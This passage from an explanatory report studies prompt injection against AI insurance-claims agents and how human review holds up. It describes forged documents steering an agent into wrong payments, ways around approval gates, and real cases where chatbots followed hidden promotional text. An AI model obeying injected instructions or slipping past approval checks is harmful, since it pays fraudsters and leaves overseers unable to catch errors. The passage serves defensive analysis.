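If the invoice contains an order to approve the claim, it reaches only the reading model, which can't call a tool or change the plan. If the repairer adds new bank details, they are labelled as coming from the invoice, so the security policy can block payment into that account. The labels also protect private information. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a simple permission to send email is too broad, because an attacker can get the agent to put sensitive data into a plausible message. With labels, the software can stop a medical report from going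 to an opposing lawyer even if the agent is allowed to write to that lawyer about other things.

The checks on labels matter as much as the separate models. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that with CaMeL's policy checks switched off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with one of the models. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack. Two further attacks succeeded without the checks because the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file exactly, and the planning model wrote a program that could carry out almost any instruction in the file. An insurer that told its agent to do whatever the claim file required could create the same weakness.

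But the plan has to depend on the documents at some point. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating agents, calls the remaining problem branch steering. Untrusted data can't add a step, but it can determine which of the planned steps the program takes. The program for the water-damage claim needs a branch such as "if the burst caused the rot, cover it; otherwise exclude it". A false record that leads the reading model to answer "burst" makes the program take the wrong branch, and the insurer pays $4,800 even though every step followed the plan.

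A stricter policy could forbid any payment that depends on an outsider's document, but the insurer could then pay almost no claims automatically. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, CaMeL's developers found in their own tests that it didn't stop a similar case, in which a document directs a payment, and they placed that case outside the attacks the system is meant to stop. The paper treats such cases as the "semantic limit" of defences that track the flow of information. The software correctly labels the value as supplied by the repairer, but the label doesn't show whether the repairer told the truth.

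### What the strongest designs cost

CaMeL makes agents more secure but much less useful, as the results from Choi and colleagues showed. Ma and colleagues found that it reduced usefulness more than any other defence on four of their five models. Zhang and Lu (2026), in *ATrust*, report similar reductions. They tested defences on agents built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, using *AgentDojo* and *AgentDyn*, a set of longer tasks in which outside material often contains harmless instructions that the agent needs to follow.

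| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, AgentDojo | Tasks completed without attack, AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded, AgentDyn | Tasks completed without attack, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 70.9% | 37.8% | 53.3% |
| User's request repeated after the documents | 35.8% | 88.8% | 31.2% | 63.3% |
| PIGuard detector | 1.2% | 49.3% | 1.7% | 10.0% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 33.9% | 0% | 0% |
| ATrust | 1.2% | 79.1% | 4.4% | 63.3% |

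*AgentDyn* tested the CaMeL defence with agents built on five models, and none of them completed any of the tasks when nobody was attacking. An insurer's agent would probably complete more of its tasks. The tasks in *AgentDyn* vary, and a planning model has to write a new program for each one before it has seen any outside material. Claims for burst pipes follow much the same steps every time, so programmers could write the plan once and test it. Nobody has measured how many claims such a system could decide.

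ATrust, Zhang and Lu's own defence, has the best balance in the table. A small trained model splits each incoming text into pieces and keeps those relevant to the user's task. The agent then treats those pieces as trusted when it judges later material. Zhang and Lu argue that injected instructions are by nature irrelevant because they lead the agent away from what the user wanted.

That argument fails for an injected approval. A statement that an adjuster blamed the burst for all the damage is among the most relevant sentences in the file, so ATrust might well keep it and use it to judge the invoice. The defence also weakened when attackers adapted to it. On *AgentDyn* with GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 3.6% of the time at first and 8.3% after an automated attacker rewrote them. Adding one sentence that vouched for the material raised the rate to 12.1%. The rate without any defence was 50.2%,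 so ATrust still removed most of the risk from ordinary injections.

Other systems restrict tool calls and lose less usefulness than CaMeL. Progent reduced usefulness by at most seven percentage points in the tests by Ma and colleagues. Revised attacks succeeded against it 7.7% of the time on GPT-4o-mini. Progent's developers reported about 0.5–4.2% in their own adaptive tests, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). That study's own attacks targeted the language model that writes Progent's rules, since the rest of the system is ordinary code. A claims agent has only a few tools, so an insurer can avoid this weakness by having people write the rules.

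ROPE, another defence that Ma and colleagues tested, accepts a sensitive value only if it comes from the user. It also reduced performance by no more than seven points. But part of the protection from both ROPE and Progent came from refusing actions that the user had left a document to specify. When an agent handles an insurance claim, the insurer's instruction doesn't contain the correct amount. ROPE would therefore have to block the payment or make an exception for figures from the invoice, and with that exception it would also accept the repairer's false figures.

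### Fixing values in ordinary code

An insurer can avoid some of these problems by never asking the model for values the insurer already has. The model that reads the documents would have no tools and would fill in a form with a price and a cause for each item on the invoice, and the page where it found them. The form would allow only certain answers, such as "burst", "slow leak" or "unclear" for the cause. Guidewire calls a restrictive format of this kind "a security control in its own right", though its sample applies the idea mainly to the request sent to the model.

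Ordinary code would do the rest.

| What the code does | What an attacker can no longer do | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the claim number from the case the insurer opened | Charge the payment to a neighbour's policy | Influence the decision on this claim |
| Takes the payee from the policy record | Redirect the money to another account | Get the right person paid too much |
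| Calculates the payment from the items and the deductible | Dictate the total | Supply a false price or cause |
| Adds up all payments on the claim | Split a large sum into several small payments | Take as much as the limit allows |

The rule on payees needs one exception, because a household may send a document asking the insurer to pay the repairer directly. The insurer could confirm the request through contact details it already holds, so that a page in the claim file isn't enough to change the account that is paid.

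This design prevents attacks that use a wrong claim number or payee, whichever model the insurer uses. It also makes an order to approve much less effective, because the form has no field for an approval. The order can still succeed indirectly if it makes the model enter a false cause, such as "burst", which a format check would accept as a valid answer.

The insurer can, however, work out the most that a false answer could cost. Let t be the trusted data, x the answers on the form, x* the correct answers and f the formula for the payment. If X is the set of answers the form allows, then:

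overpayment ≤ max f(t, x) − f(t, x*), taking the largest value over every x in X

Suppose the insurer has confirmed the two prices, $2,200 for the burst damage and $3,600 for the rot, and only the causes are in doubt. The code covers an item if the burst caused it, subtracts the $1,000 deductible and never pays less than zero. That leaves four possible payments:

| Items put down to the burst | Payment |
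|---|---|
| Neither | $0 |
| First item only (correct) | $1,200 |
| Rot only | $2,600 |
| Both | $4,800 |

No wording in any document can make this system overpay by more than $4,800 − $1,200 = $3,600. This limit is more dependable than any attack success rate because it doesn't depend on the attacker's skill or the model's behaviour. But the design helps little with this claim, since $3,600 is exactly what the household wanted. If the repairer can also inflate the prices, the loss could rise to whatever total the insurer pays without approval. The same table covers the plumber who wants the claim denied, and who could cost the household its entire $1,200 by giving a false cause for the first item.

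### Checking against independent records

To do better, the insurer has to reduce the number of false answers the system accepts, which requires evidence the attacker didn't write. The household's addendum is easy to check because the software can search the insurer's inspection system for a visit to that address and read the adjuster's finding there. If no visit took place, the code ignores the claimed finding, however convincing the page looks. This blocks false records about anything the insurer can check against its own records.

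Guidewire's guidance includes a limited version of this check. The model must return facts such as a premium, a date or the status of the cover in a fixed format, with the field where it found each one. Software then compares each fact with the source data before anyone sees the summary. This would catch a false statement about the policy. However, the sample has no category for the cause of a loss, and most insurers would have no trusted field to compare it with. Checking against the invoice would only confirm that the model had copied the repairer's lie correctly.

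The records also have to be independent of the agent. Otherwise it might find its own earlier mistake in the insurer's database and treat it as confirmation, so the check should use only entries that the agent can't write. Documents from the household and the repairer may not be independent of each other either, since both gain if the insurer pays for the rot.

Some claims can be checked against good independent evidence. Allianz's agents for spoiled food compare each claim with weather records, which no claimant can alter. A slow leak under a sink leaves no public record, so the insurer may have to send someone to inspect the floor or consult a second plumber of its own choosing. Checking claims against independent evidence is the only defence described so far that can stop attacks that use forged evidence.

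A visit costs money, so it makes sense only when the risk is high enough. Suppose one costs $250, an invented figure, and always reveals the true cause. If p is the chance that the agent would otherwise wrongly pay $3,600, the visit is worthwhile when:

p × 3,600 > 250, or p > 6.9%

Models misjudged the event or its cause in roughly a quarter of the cases in *InsClaimBench*, with no attacker involved. Not all of those mistakes would lead to an overpayment, but they seem common enough that a doubtful cause could justify an inspection visit quite often. If households learned which kinds of claims the insurer never inspects, dishonest ones would file those, so some visits should be random.

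No published study seems to have measured how much such checks reduce wrongful payments by a claims agent. Their benefit depends on how often the insurer holds a relevant record, and on what the software does when there is none. Honest households lose money if the code treats every missing record as proof of a lie, but the false addendum works again if the code ignores missing records. The code could instead mark the cause as "unclear" and hold back the disputed $3,600 until someone investigates, and the insurer could pay the undisputed $1,200 in the meantime.

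## Studies of human review

If an insurer withholds the disputed $3,600 until someone investigates, the outcome depends on whether that person notices what the agent missed. People often accept a machine's recommendation when they should question it, which is called automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. A manager makes an error of commission by approving $4,800 because the agent recommended it, and an error of omission by never asking about the rot because the agent's summary leaves it out.

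Trials with claims handlers are hard to find, so the closest evidence comes from studies of people who check benefits, loans, debt cases and diagnoses. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable reviewers are for the result.

### Skilled people and wrong advice

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 125 caseworkers who help people in Los Angeles apply for benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules for food assistance. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers set the chatbot's accuracy for each person in this second group, from 53% to 100%.

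Caseworkers who worked alone answered 49% of questions correctly, and the most accurate chatbots raised this by 27 percentage points. But on the 35 questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, accuracy was 38% without a suggestion and 18.5% with the wrong one. On the easiest of these questions, accuracy fell from 75% to about 30%, so many caseworkers gave up an answer they would probably have got right by themselves.

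The caseworkers also couldn't judge how accurate their chatbot was. Their estimates had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04). Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues similarly found that 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI's advice on hiring and lending as a fair one's.

People trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Doctors who received sound recommendations chose the right diagnosis 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those whose recommendations contained planted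 errors in three of the six cases. If the second group did as well as the first on the three sound cases, its accuracy on the flawed ones was about 62%.

Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

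Other studies have found much smaller effects. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, showing staff a more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, all of which tested experts on tasks from their own work. This is moderately good news for insurers, because an experienced adjuster knows that a floor doesn't rot overnight and might doubt the household's story for that reason alone.

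Error rates in such studies can be misleadingly low, though, if they include cases where the advice was right. In a trial of AI for lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), wrong AI output led pathologists into a mistake in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so it misled pathologists in 10% of those. The 10% rate is the relevant one for attacks, because an attacker manipulates a claim to make the AI's advice wrong.

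### Trials where review worked

The most encouraging result for document review comes from debt collection. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, a US court can grant the collector a default judgment, but staff should first check that the collector's papers meet the legal requirements. This check resembles claims review because a party with a stake in the outcome supplies the file and nobody argues the other side.

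*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which 66 law students reviewed real files from the Superior Court of Los Angeles. Half worked alone, and the other half saw a language model's verdict on each requirement, with quotations linked to the original page. The students who had the model's help were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. They caught most of the model's mistakes but followed some of them.

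One of the defects was a request for more money than the original complaint allowed, similar to the problem in the water-damage claim. Students with the assistant rejected 94% of these requests, compared with 61% for students alone, though each group reviewed only 18 such files. The assistant did not help students catch gaps in the record of who had owned the debt. Each group caught three out of six. Worledge and colleagues saw the clearest gains where students had to search many pages for a fact that they could check quickly once someone had found it.

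Seeing an algorithm's reasons also helped loan officers in a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University. Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that officers who could see the algorithm's main reasons did not overrule it much more often, but chose better when to do so. They overruled it mainly when its reasons contradicted each other. This reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing risky approvals, while officers who disagreed too often made decisions worse. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that loan officers at a small-business lender added more profit when they gathered "soft" information, and less when mentally tired or averse to algorithms.

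Warnings can help too. In a follow-up to the trial in Pakistan, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 doctors six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained errors (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 2026). Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on the combined ratings of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others.

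An insurer should be careful about copying the traffic light, because the other models were checking ChatGPT's mistakes, and nobody had written the case notes to deceive them. If three models read the household's false addendum, all three might rate the $4,800 as sound, and a green light would then make the manager less suspicious.

### Checking work that looks finished

An agent presents its reviewer with a finished piece of work, which may be harder to question than a single suggestion. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to supervise a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's program passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence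 at four or five out of five.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the difference must be repair time. Seeing an obvious failure seemed to make them briefly more attentive. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These samples are small, but if the effect is real, it is a problem for claims review, where many honest files may separate one manipulated file from the next.

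Reviewers can miss an agent's errors even when they can see everything it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 participants. Participants found the agent's step-by-step log long and tiresome, and they missed small errors that changed the result. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to accuracy. With the new display, participants who missed an error were more confident than before that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Claims reviewers could make the same mistake, because an agent can follow a reasonable process and still make a wrong payment if it relies on a forged inspection.

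### How an approval gate works

An insurer can make sure that a person at least has the chance to object by putting an approval gate in front of certain actions. The sample design from Guidewire works like this:

1. The model reads the claim documents and returns a summary, a recommended action and an estimate of the exposure in dollars. The software saves all three.
2. The software checks whether the recommended action is "settle" or the estimate exceeds a set threshold. If neither is true, it carries out the action.
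3. If either is true and nobody has recorded a decision, the software marks the claim as pending and stops.
4. A person reviews the claim and sends back a decision with the same session identifier.
5. The software reloads the saved claim, then carries out the action or records the rejection.

The pause is sound because ordinary code enforces it and the model can't bypass step 3. The weakness is in step 2, where both conditions depend on what the model wrote after reading the claimant's documents. The sample prompt doesn't limit the model to a fixed list of actions. If the model wrote "pay the claim" instead of "settle" and estimated the exposure at $4,800, a gate with a $5,000 threshold would not trigger the pause.

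Denials can avoid human review more easily. The agent can recommend closing a claim with no action, and a letter from the plumber could lead it to do so with an exposure of zero. Neither condition for review would apply, so no person would see the file. Guidewire's planning questions are stricter than its sample code, since they call for approval of any action that changes a record or affects a policyholder who didn't request the action.

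A safer gate would check the total paid on the claim, including the new request, instead of the model's estimate of exposure. The system of record holds the earlier payments, and the agent can't understate the new one because the amount it requests is the amount that will be paid. A separate rule would stop every denial or closure for human review, whatever the estimated exposure.

The approval also needs protection. In Guidewire's example, the request that resumes a paused claim contains the claim number, the session identifier and the word "approved", but nothing that proves who sent it. The session identifier includes the claim number, which a claimant would know. A real product may check the sender elsewhere. If it doesn't, anyone who can send requests to that software could approve a payment, and so could an agent with a suitable tool.

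The insurer should therefore require approvers to sign in with an account that the agent can't use. The software should tie each approval to one payee, one amount and one version of the claim file, so that a manager who approves $1,200 for the household doesn't also approve $4,800 or a new bank account. Guidewire's checklist also covers who stands in for an absent approver and what happens if no decision arrives in time. In the court experiment, unanswered items were marked as satisfied when time ran out. A payment system should instead hold the money until someone decides, and alert staff before a legal deadline passes.

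### Which claims a person should see

The insurer also has to choose how many claims to send through the gate. Suppose it receives 10,000 claims a month and 1% of them, or 100, contain a manipulated document that will cause a $3,600 overpayment unless a reviewer stops it. A reviewer spends 15 minutes on a file and catches 60% of the manipulated ones. All these figures are invented, as are the following:

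- 1,500 claims exceed $5,000, but they include only 10 of the manipulated ones, because most attackers stay below the threshold.
- A random sample covers 5% of claims.
- A screening program flags 800 claims as doubtful, including 50 of the manipulated ones.

If M is the number of manipulated claims, L the loss on each, s the share of them that reaches a reviewer and d the share of those that the reviewer catches, then:

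loss missed = M × L × (1 − s × d)

| Claims reviewed | Hours a month | Manipulated claims caught | Loss missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 2,500 | 60 | $144,000 |
| 1,500 above $5,000 | 375 | 6 | $338,400 |
| 500 at random | 125 | 3 | $349,200 |
| 800 flagged as doubtful | 200 | 30 | $252,000 |
| All 10,000, in 4 minutes each, with 20% caught | 667 | 20 | $288,000 |

Reviewing every claim stops the most fraud, as long as reviewers stay careful. The last row shows that if they hurry, full review could take more than three times as many hours as careful review of only the flagged claims and still miss more fraud. With these numbers, full review catches more than flagged review only if reviewers checking every claim detect more than 30% of manipulated files (0.5 × 0.6).

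*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) also finds, using a model of reviewers who tire, that sending more actions to a person can make a system less safe. Reports from users of AI agents that handle computer files show how this happens. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and linked 80 to people who had let the agent proceed without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

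At $40 an hour, reviewing all the claims instead of only the flagged ones costs another $92,000 a month and prevents another $108,000 in losses. If half as many claims were manipulated, the extra review would cost more than it saves. The $108,000 includes only losses from attacks, so wider review is more worthwhile if reviewers also catch some of the agent's ordinary mistakes.

A threshold is useful because it limits the size of any single mistake, but it protects poorly against people who know where it is. Flagging looks far more efficient, and a simulation of US food assistance also suggests this. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) used records of past errors to compare ways of choosing cases for a second check before payment. Choosing cases by a statistical risk score alone typically cost about seven times as much as combining that score with specific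 warnings from an AI, in states where both methods could get errors below a federal penalty threshold.

That advantage comes partly from the simulation's assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that a reviewer needs five minutes to check an AI warning and corrects 80% of the real errors, but needs ten minutes to search part of a case without a warning and succeeds half the time. No real AI produced the warnings. Chohlas-Wood also assumed that an AI can't spot income from a job the applicant never mentioned, because the documents contain no trace of it. The repairer's lie about the rot would be just as hard to flag if the rest of the file was consistent with it.

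Flags are also less reliable when the agent itself decides which claims are doubtful, because a model that accepted the false addendum probably won't flag that claim. If the flagged group contained 10 of the manipulated claims instead of 50, reviewers would catch only six, the same number as with the threshold. Flags based on the insurer's own records reduce this risk. Reviewers can also introduce errors. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that when lenders review a model's uncertain predictions, their overrides can leave protected groups worse off than the model alone would.

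The random sample prevents the least fraud, but it is the only one of the cheaper schemes that can reveal what the others miss. The review must be thorough to do this. Chohlas-Wood describes how auditors of US food assistance re-interview a random sample of households and collect new information about them. A clean result from ordinary review does not rule out manipulation. In the invented example, reviewers would find nothing in 500 random files about 5% of the time, even with 100 manipulated claims arriving every month.

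The insurer also has to measure d, its reviewers' detection rate. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose testing whether people recognise mistakes in AI-generated advice. An insurer could slip 50 files with known errors into the normal queue, with payment disabled for those files. If reviewers caught 30, the true rate would probably lie between 46% and 72%, which is a wide range but much better than a guess.

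### What the reviewer needs

A manager who sees only the agent's summary of the water-damage claim has little chance of correcting it, because an attack can also put a false reason into the summary. The manager needs the original invoice, the household's other papers, and the text that the software extracted from them, because hidden instructions show up in that text. Ideally the manager would decide what caused the rot before seeing the agent's answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this order and also recommends asking reviewers to give a reason whether they agree or disagree.

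Forming their own view before seeing an AI's takes reviewers longer and doesn't always stop them from adopting the AI's mistakes. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimate before they saw an AI's. In 38 of 560 assessments, they then abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one, and in 29 they corrected a mistake after seeing the AI's estimate.

Each fact in the summary should come with its source, as it did for the law students. But an accurate quotation from the false addendum would still mislead the manager, so the display also has to show who sent each document. It should put conflicting statements side by side, such as "slow leak" on the invoice and "burst" in the addendum.

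Reviewers also need the power to refuse, or to hold back the disputed part of a payment. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that nobody who benefits from an approval should review it. By that rule, an insurer shouldn't reward reviewers for how many claims they close or for keeping payouts low.

Finally, reviewers need enough time. Attorneys at the Los Angeles court have to check more than a dozen requirements in each case, and they spend about four minutes on it. The files that Worledge and colleagues studied averaged about 55 pages. In a sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the court had rejected none for the defects the researchers looked for, although six had flaws that should have prevented a judgment. The law students had up to ten minutes and a checklist, and even those without the assistant rejected most cases with such flaws.

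### The dispute over mandatory review

Supporters of mandatory review argue that a person can notice things that aren't in the file, hear the household's side and take responsibility for the result. The argument is about fairness as well as accuracy. *Better together*, a legal article on the EU's AI Act, notes that the EU's Court of Justice has linked human intervention in automated decisions to fairness. A household that loses $1,200 through a wrongful denial may reasonably want someone who can listen and change the decision, even if that person makes as many mistakes as the software.

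Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, made the best-known case against relying on human oversight requirements in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect of them. The requirement then gives a false sense of security and makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the reviewer instead of on the organisation that chose the system or the company that sold it. Lawsuits against the US health insurers Cigna and UnitedHealth make the related claim that software in effect made decisions medical staff were supposed to make.

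The newer trials support much of this. Caseworkers, doctors and programmers all missed errors they had the skills to find, and the programmers were usually confident when they missed them. A claims manager with four minutes and a misleading summary would be in a similar position. Disciplining that manager for approving a $4,800 payment would not prevent the next wrong one.

Review does work in some settings, as it did for the law students and the loan officers. Green allows for this, and would have agencies produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and submit that evidence to public review. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* similarly argues that oversight can work but often fails, so the law should require tests of it.

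Removing the reviewer would not answer Green's objection either, since the agent's mistakes would then go straight to payment. An insurer would do better to test its reviewers on manipulated files, under their normal workload, and publish or at least record how many they catch. If they catch few, the insurer can give them more time and better evidence, or stop letting the agent handle that kind of claim. Testing also keeps responsibility with the managers who set the workload and chose the agent, no matter who clicked "approve".

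## Incidents, court cases and reports from insurers

Experiments can show how a claims agent or its reviewer fails, but only insurers' files could show how often that happens with real claims. Outsiders learn about those files mainly from companies' advertising and from lawsuits. Courts can make companies hand over documents they would not otherwise publish, but the main lawsuits so far concern older software that patients blame for wrongful denials.

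### What insurers and suppliers report

The clearest figure from an insurer is still Allianz's 49.7% for German pet claims. It covers a fixed pipeline, so it doesn't measure how many claims AI agents pay.

Sources disagree about whether insurers' AI agents are past the pilot stage. Imsirovic of AM Best considers them mostly early pilots. Richard Hartley, CEO of the software supplier Cytora, argued in June 2026 that they are beyond pilots, shortly after his company installed its software at Zurich Insurance (O'Hanlon, 2026, *Cytora CEO says Zurich proves agentic AI is beyond pilots*). Both could be right, since one large insurer can use agents routinely while most others are still testing them. An agent in routine use may also do nothing riskier than sort incoming documents.

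Suppliers are selling AI agents for insurance claims. Claims Journal's *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026) describes four new products. All the figures in this table come from the companies that make the products.

| Supplier | What the product does | What the supplier reports |
|---|---|---|
| CLARA Analytics | Assigns a team of agents to each complex injury claim, from first report to resolution | Adjusters stay in control of decisions |
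| Cozmo AI | Takes in claims, chases documents and prepares repair estimates | In one early deployment, estimates took under 10 minutes instead of one to two days |
| Finch | Builds a claim record from emails and looks for missing costs | It has analysed 315,000 documents from more than 15,000 property claims |
| Shift Technology | Ranks claims, guides handlers and automates tasks | Early adopters report 60% automation, over 99% accuracy and 3% lower claims losses |

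Of these figures, Shift's 60% is the closest to a share of claims paid without a person, but an "automation rate" can mean several things. If every claim involves five tasks and the software does three of them, the rate is 60%, and a person may still approve every payment. If the software does all five on 60% of claims and none on the rest, the rate is also 60%, but nobody checks most of the payments.

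The 99% accuracy figure also needs a definition. Claims experts in *InsClaimBench* disagreed on nearly 9% of judgments, so an agent could hardly match an independent expert 99% of the time on similar claims. Shift's customers may handle easier claims, or they may count an assessment as accurate if nobody later corrects it. In the second case, an approval caused by an injected instruction would count as accurate if nobody noticed it. Lower claims losses are also ambiguous, because an insurer can reduce them by refusing fraudulent claims or by underpaying honest ones.

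Some of these products are made for people who want the insurer to pay. Cozmo sells to networks of repair firms as well as to companies that administer claims. Finch serves public adjusters, whom policyholders hire to negotiate with insurers. In the water-damage claim, AI could therefore have prepared both the repairer's estimate and the household's demand before the insurer's agent read either. In a sample of claims, Finch found that insurers' and public adjusters' estimates differed by nearly 50% on average. This doesn't show whose estimates were right, since people tend to hire a public adjuster when they think an offer is too low.

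Claims managers seem less keen to hand over decisions than some advertising suggests. *Why claims leaders want AI to automate tasks, not decisions* (Davis, 2026) reports that they want software to take over particular tasks and leave the judgment to people. CLARA's promise to adjusters fits that preference.

### Hidden text in a bank report and in emails

People have already found hidden instructions for AI systems in real documents. Turrin's *I Found a Prompt Injection Attack* describes a report on tokenised deposits (bank deposits recorded as digital tokens) with transparent text on the cover and page 9. Human readers couldn't see the text, which told AI systems to present RWA.io, the company behind the report, as the leading platform in its field. Pilsoo Kim, a researcher at the Korea Financial Telecommunications & Clearings Institute, noticed the instructions after converting the file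 to plain text.

To see whether the text worked, Turrin gave the report to four chatbots and asked which company was the recommended solution or leading source. ChatGPT, SuperGrok and Claude named RWA.io, though Claude also warned about the hidden instructions. Gemini gave a different name. Turrin counts this as two successes out of four. There is little doubt that the text was there, because Turrin and Kim both saw it and the company didn't dispute it. Its effect is much less certain, because the question closely matched the hidden wording and a chatbot that had just read a report by RWA.io might have named the company anyway. To test for this, Turrin would have needed to ask the same question about a copy without the hidden text.

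RWA.io's chief executive told Turrin that the company hadn't known about the text and was trying to trace it. Turrin suspects whoever edited or formatted the report. Similarly, if the household's invoice contained a hidden order to approve the claim, the repairer or the firm that designed the repairer's invoice template might have written it, and the household might not know about it. An insurer that finds such text has good reason to investigate, but it shouldn't treat the text as proof that the claimant committed fraud.

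Scammers also hide harmless text in emails, apparently to make the whole email look harmless. Bertiger and Wescott, who work for the email-security company Sublime, describe two such emails aimed at AI filters. One posed as a notice about renewing cloud storage and contained part of a real Adidas newsletter in size-zero type. The other posed as a health-insurance message and included a passage from a romance novel in almost the same colour as the background. Sublime's software caught both.

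Neither email contained instructions for the filter. The senders wanted it to let a message through, which it routinely does. Bertiger and Wescott describe such a decision as "incorrect, but well within the bounds of its design". An approval caused by prompt injection also fits that description. The equivalent trick in a claim file would be to surround a doubtful invoice with pages of genuine but irrelevant paperwork.

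Bertiger and Wescott add that less than 1% of the prompt injection they see takes the blunt form seen in headlines. They think attackers may have switched to other forms because developers now expect that one. Sublime can count only the attacks it recognises, and it sells protection against them, so the figure is better evidence of attackers' habits than of how often they succeed.

### Why a successful attack may stay secret

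Neither the bank report nor the scam emails are cases of prompt injection getting a claim, loan or refund approved. Such an approval would be much harder to spot from outside, because the payment looks normal and the household has no reason to complain. An insurer that discovers the injection may record it as ordinary fraud, and has good reason to keep quiet because publicity would embarrass it and could encourage other claimants to try the same thing.

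A lack of public cases would therefore be weak evidence that attacks are rare. Let N be the number of successful attacks, d the chance that the insurer discovers what happened, and r the chance that a discovered case becomes public. If the cases are independent, the chance that none becomes public is:

P = (1 − d × r)ᴺ

As a hypothetical example, if insurers discover 5% of successful attacks (d) and 2% of those become public (r), each successful attack has a 0.1% chance of becoming public (d × r = 0.001). With 500 successful attacks, the chance that none becomes public is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. At $3,600 each, those attacks would have cost insurers $1.8 million. It would take about 3,000 successful attacks to bring the chance that none becomes public down to 5%.

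Someone who initially thought zero attacks and 500 attacks were equally likely should, after hearing of no case, raise the probability of zero only slightly, from 50% to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.61), or about 62%. The absence of reported cases would be stronger evidence that there were no attacks if insurers regularly searched the extracted text of paid claims and published the results, because d and r would both be higher.

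### False claims made with AI

People can also use AI to make false evidence. Insurance executives at the ITC Vegas conference warned that AI-generated fake claims were outpacing the industry's defences, according to Insurance Business' *AI-assisted fraud is surging, and insurers are scrambling to keep up* (2026). This kind of fraud does not depend on an AI agent deciding the claim, because a convincing generated photograph of a ruined floor could also deceive a human adjuster.

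Executives who warn about fraud know only about the false claims that their staff catch, so an apparent surge could come from more fraud, better detection or both. Their concern is still plausible, because forging an image or document once took some skill and now takes little more than a chatbot.

Some false claims may begin with bad advice from a chatbot. Hughes (2026), in *How ChatGPT is turning honest claimants into insurance fraudsters*, holds insurers and technology providers partly responsible for this. Suppose the household asks a chatbot to make its letter more persuasive. The chatbot leaves out the slow leak and writes that the burst caused all the damage, and the household sends the letter without checking it. If the chatbot also invents a visit by the insurer's adjuster, the letter contains the kind of false record used in data injection, even though nobody planned an attack. Asking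 the household might be enough to clear this up.

### Cigna's PxDx system

Wrongful denials are easier to find, because patients know when an insurer has refused to pay and can sue. Patients have sued the US health insurer Cigna over a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had used the process to deny more than 300,000 payment requests in two months. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

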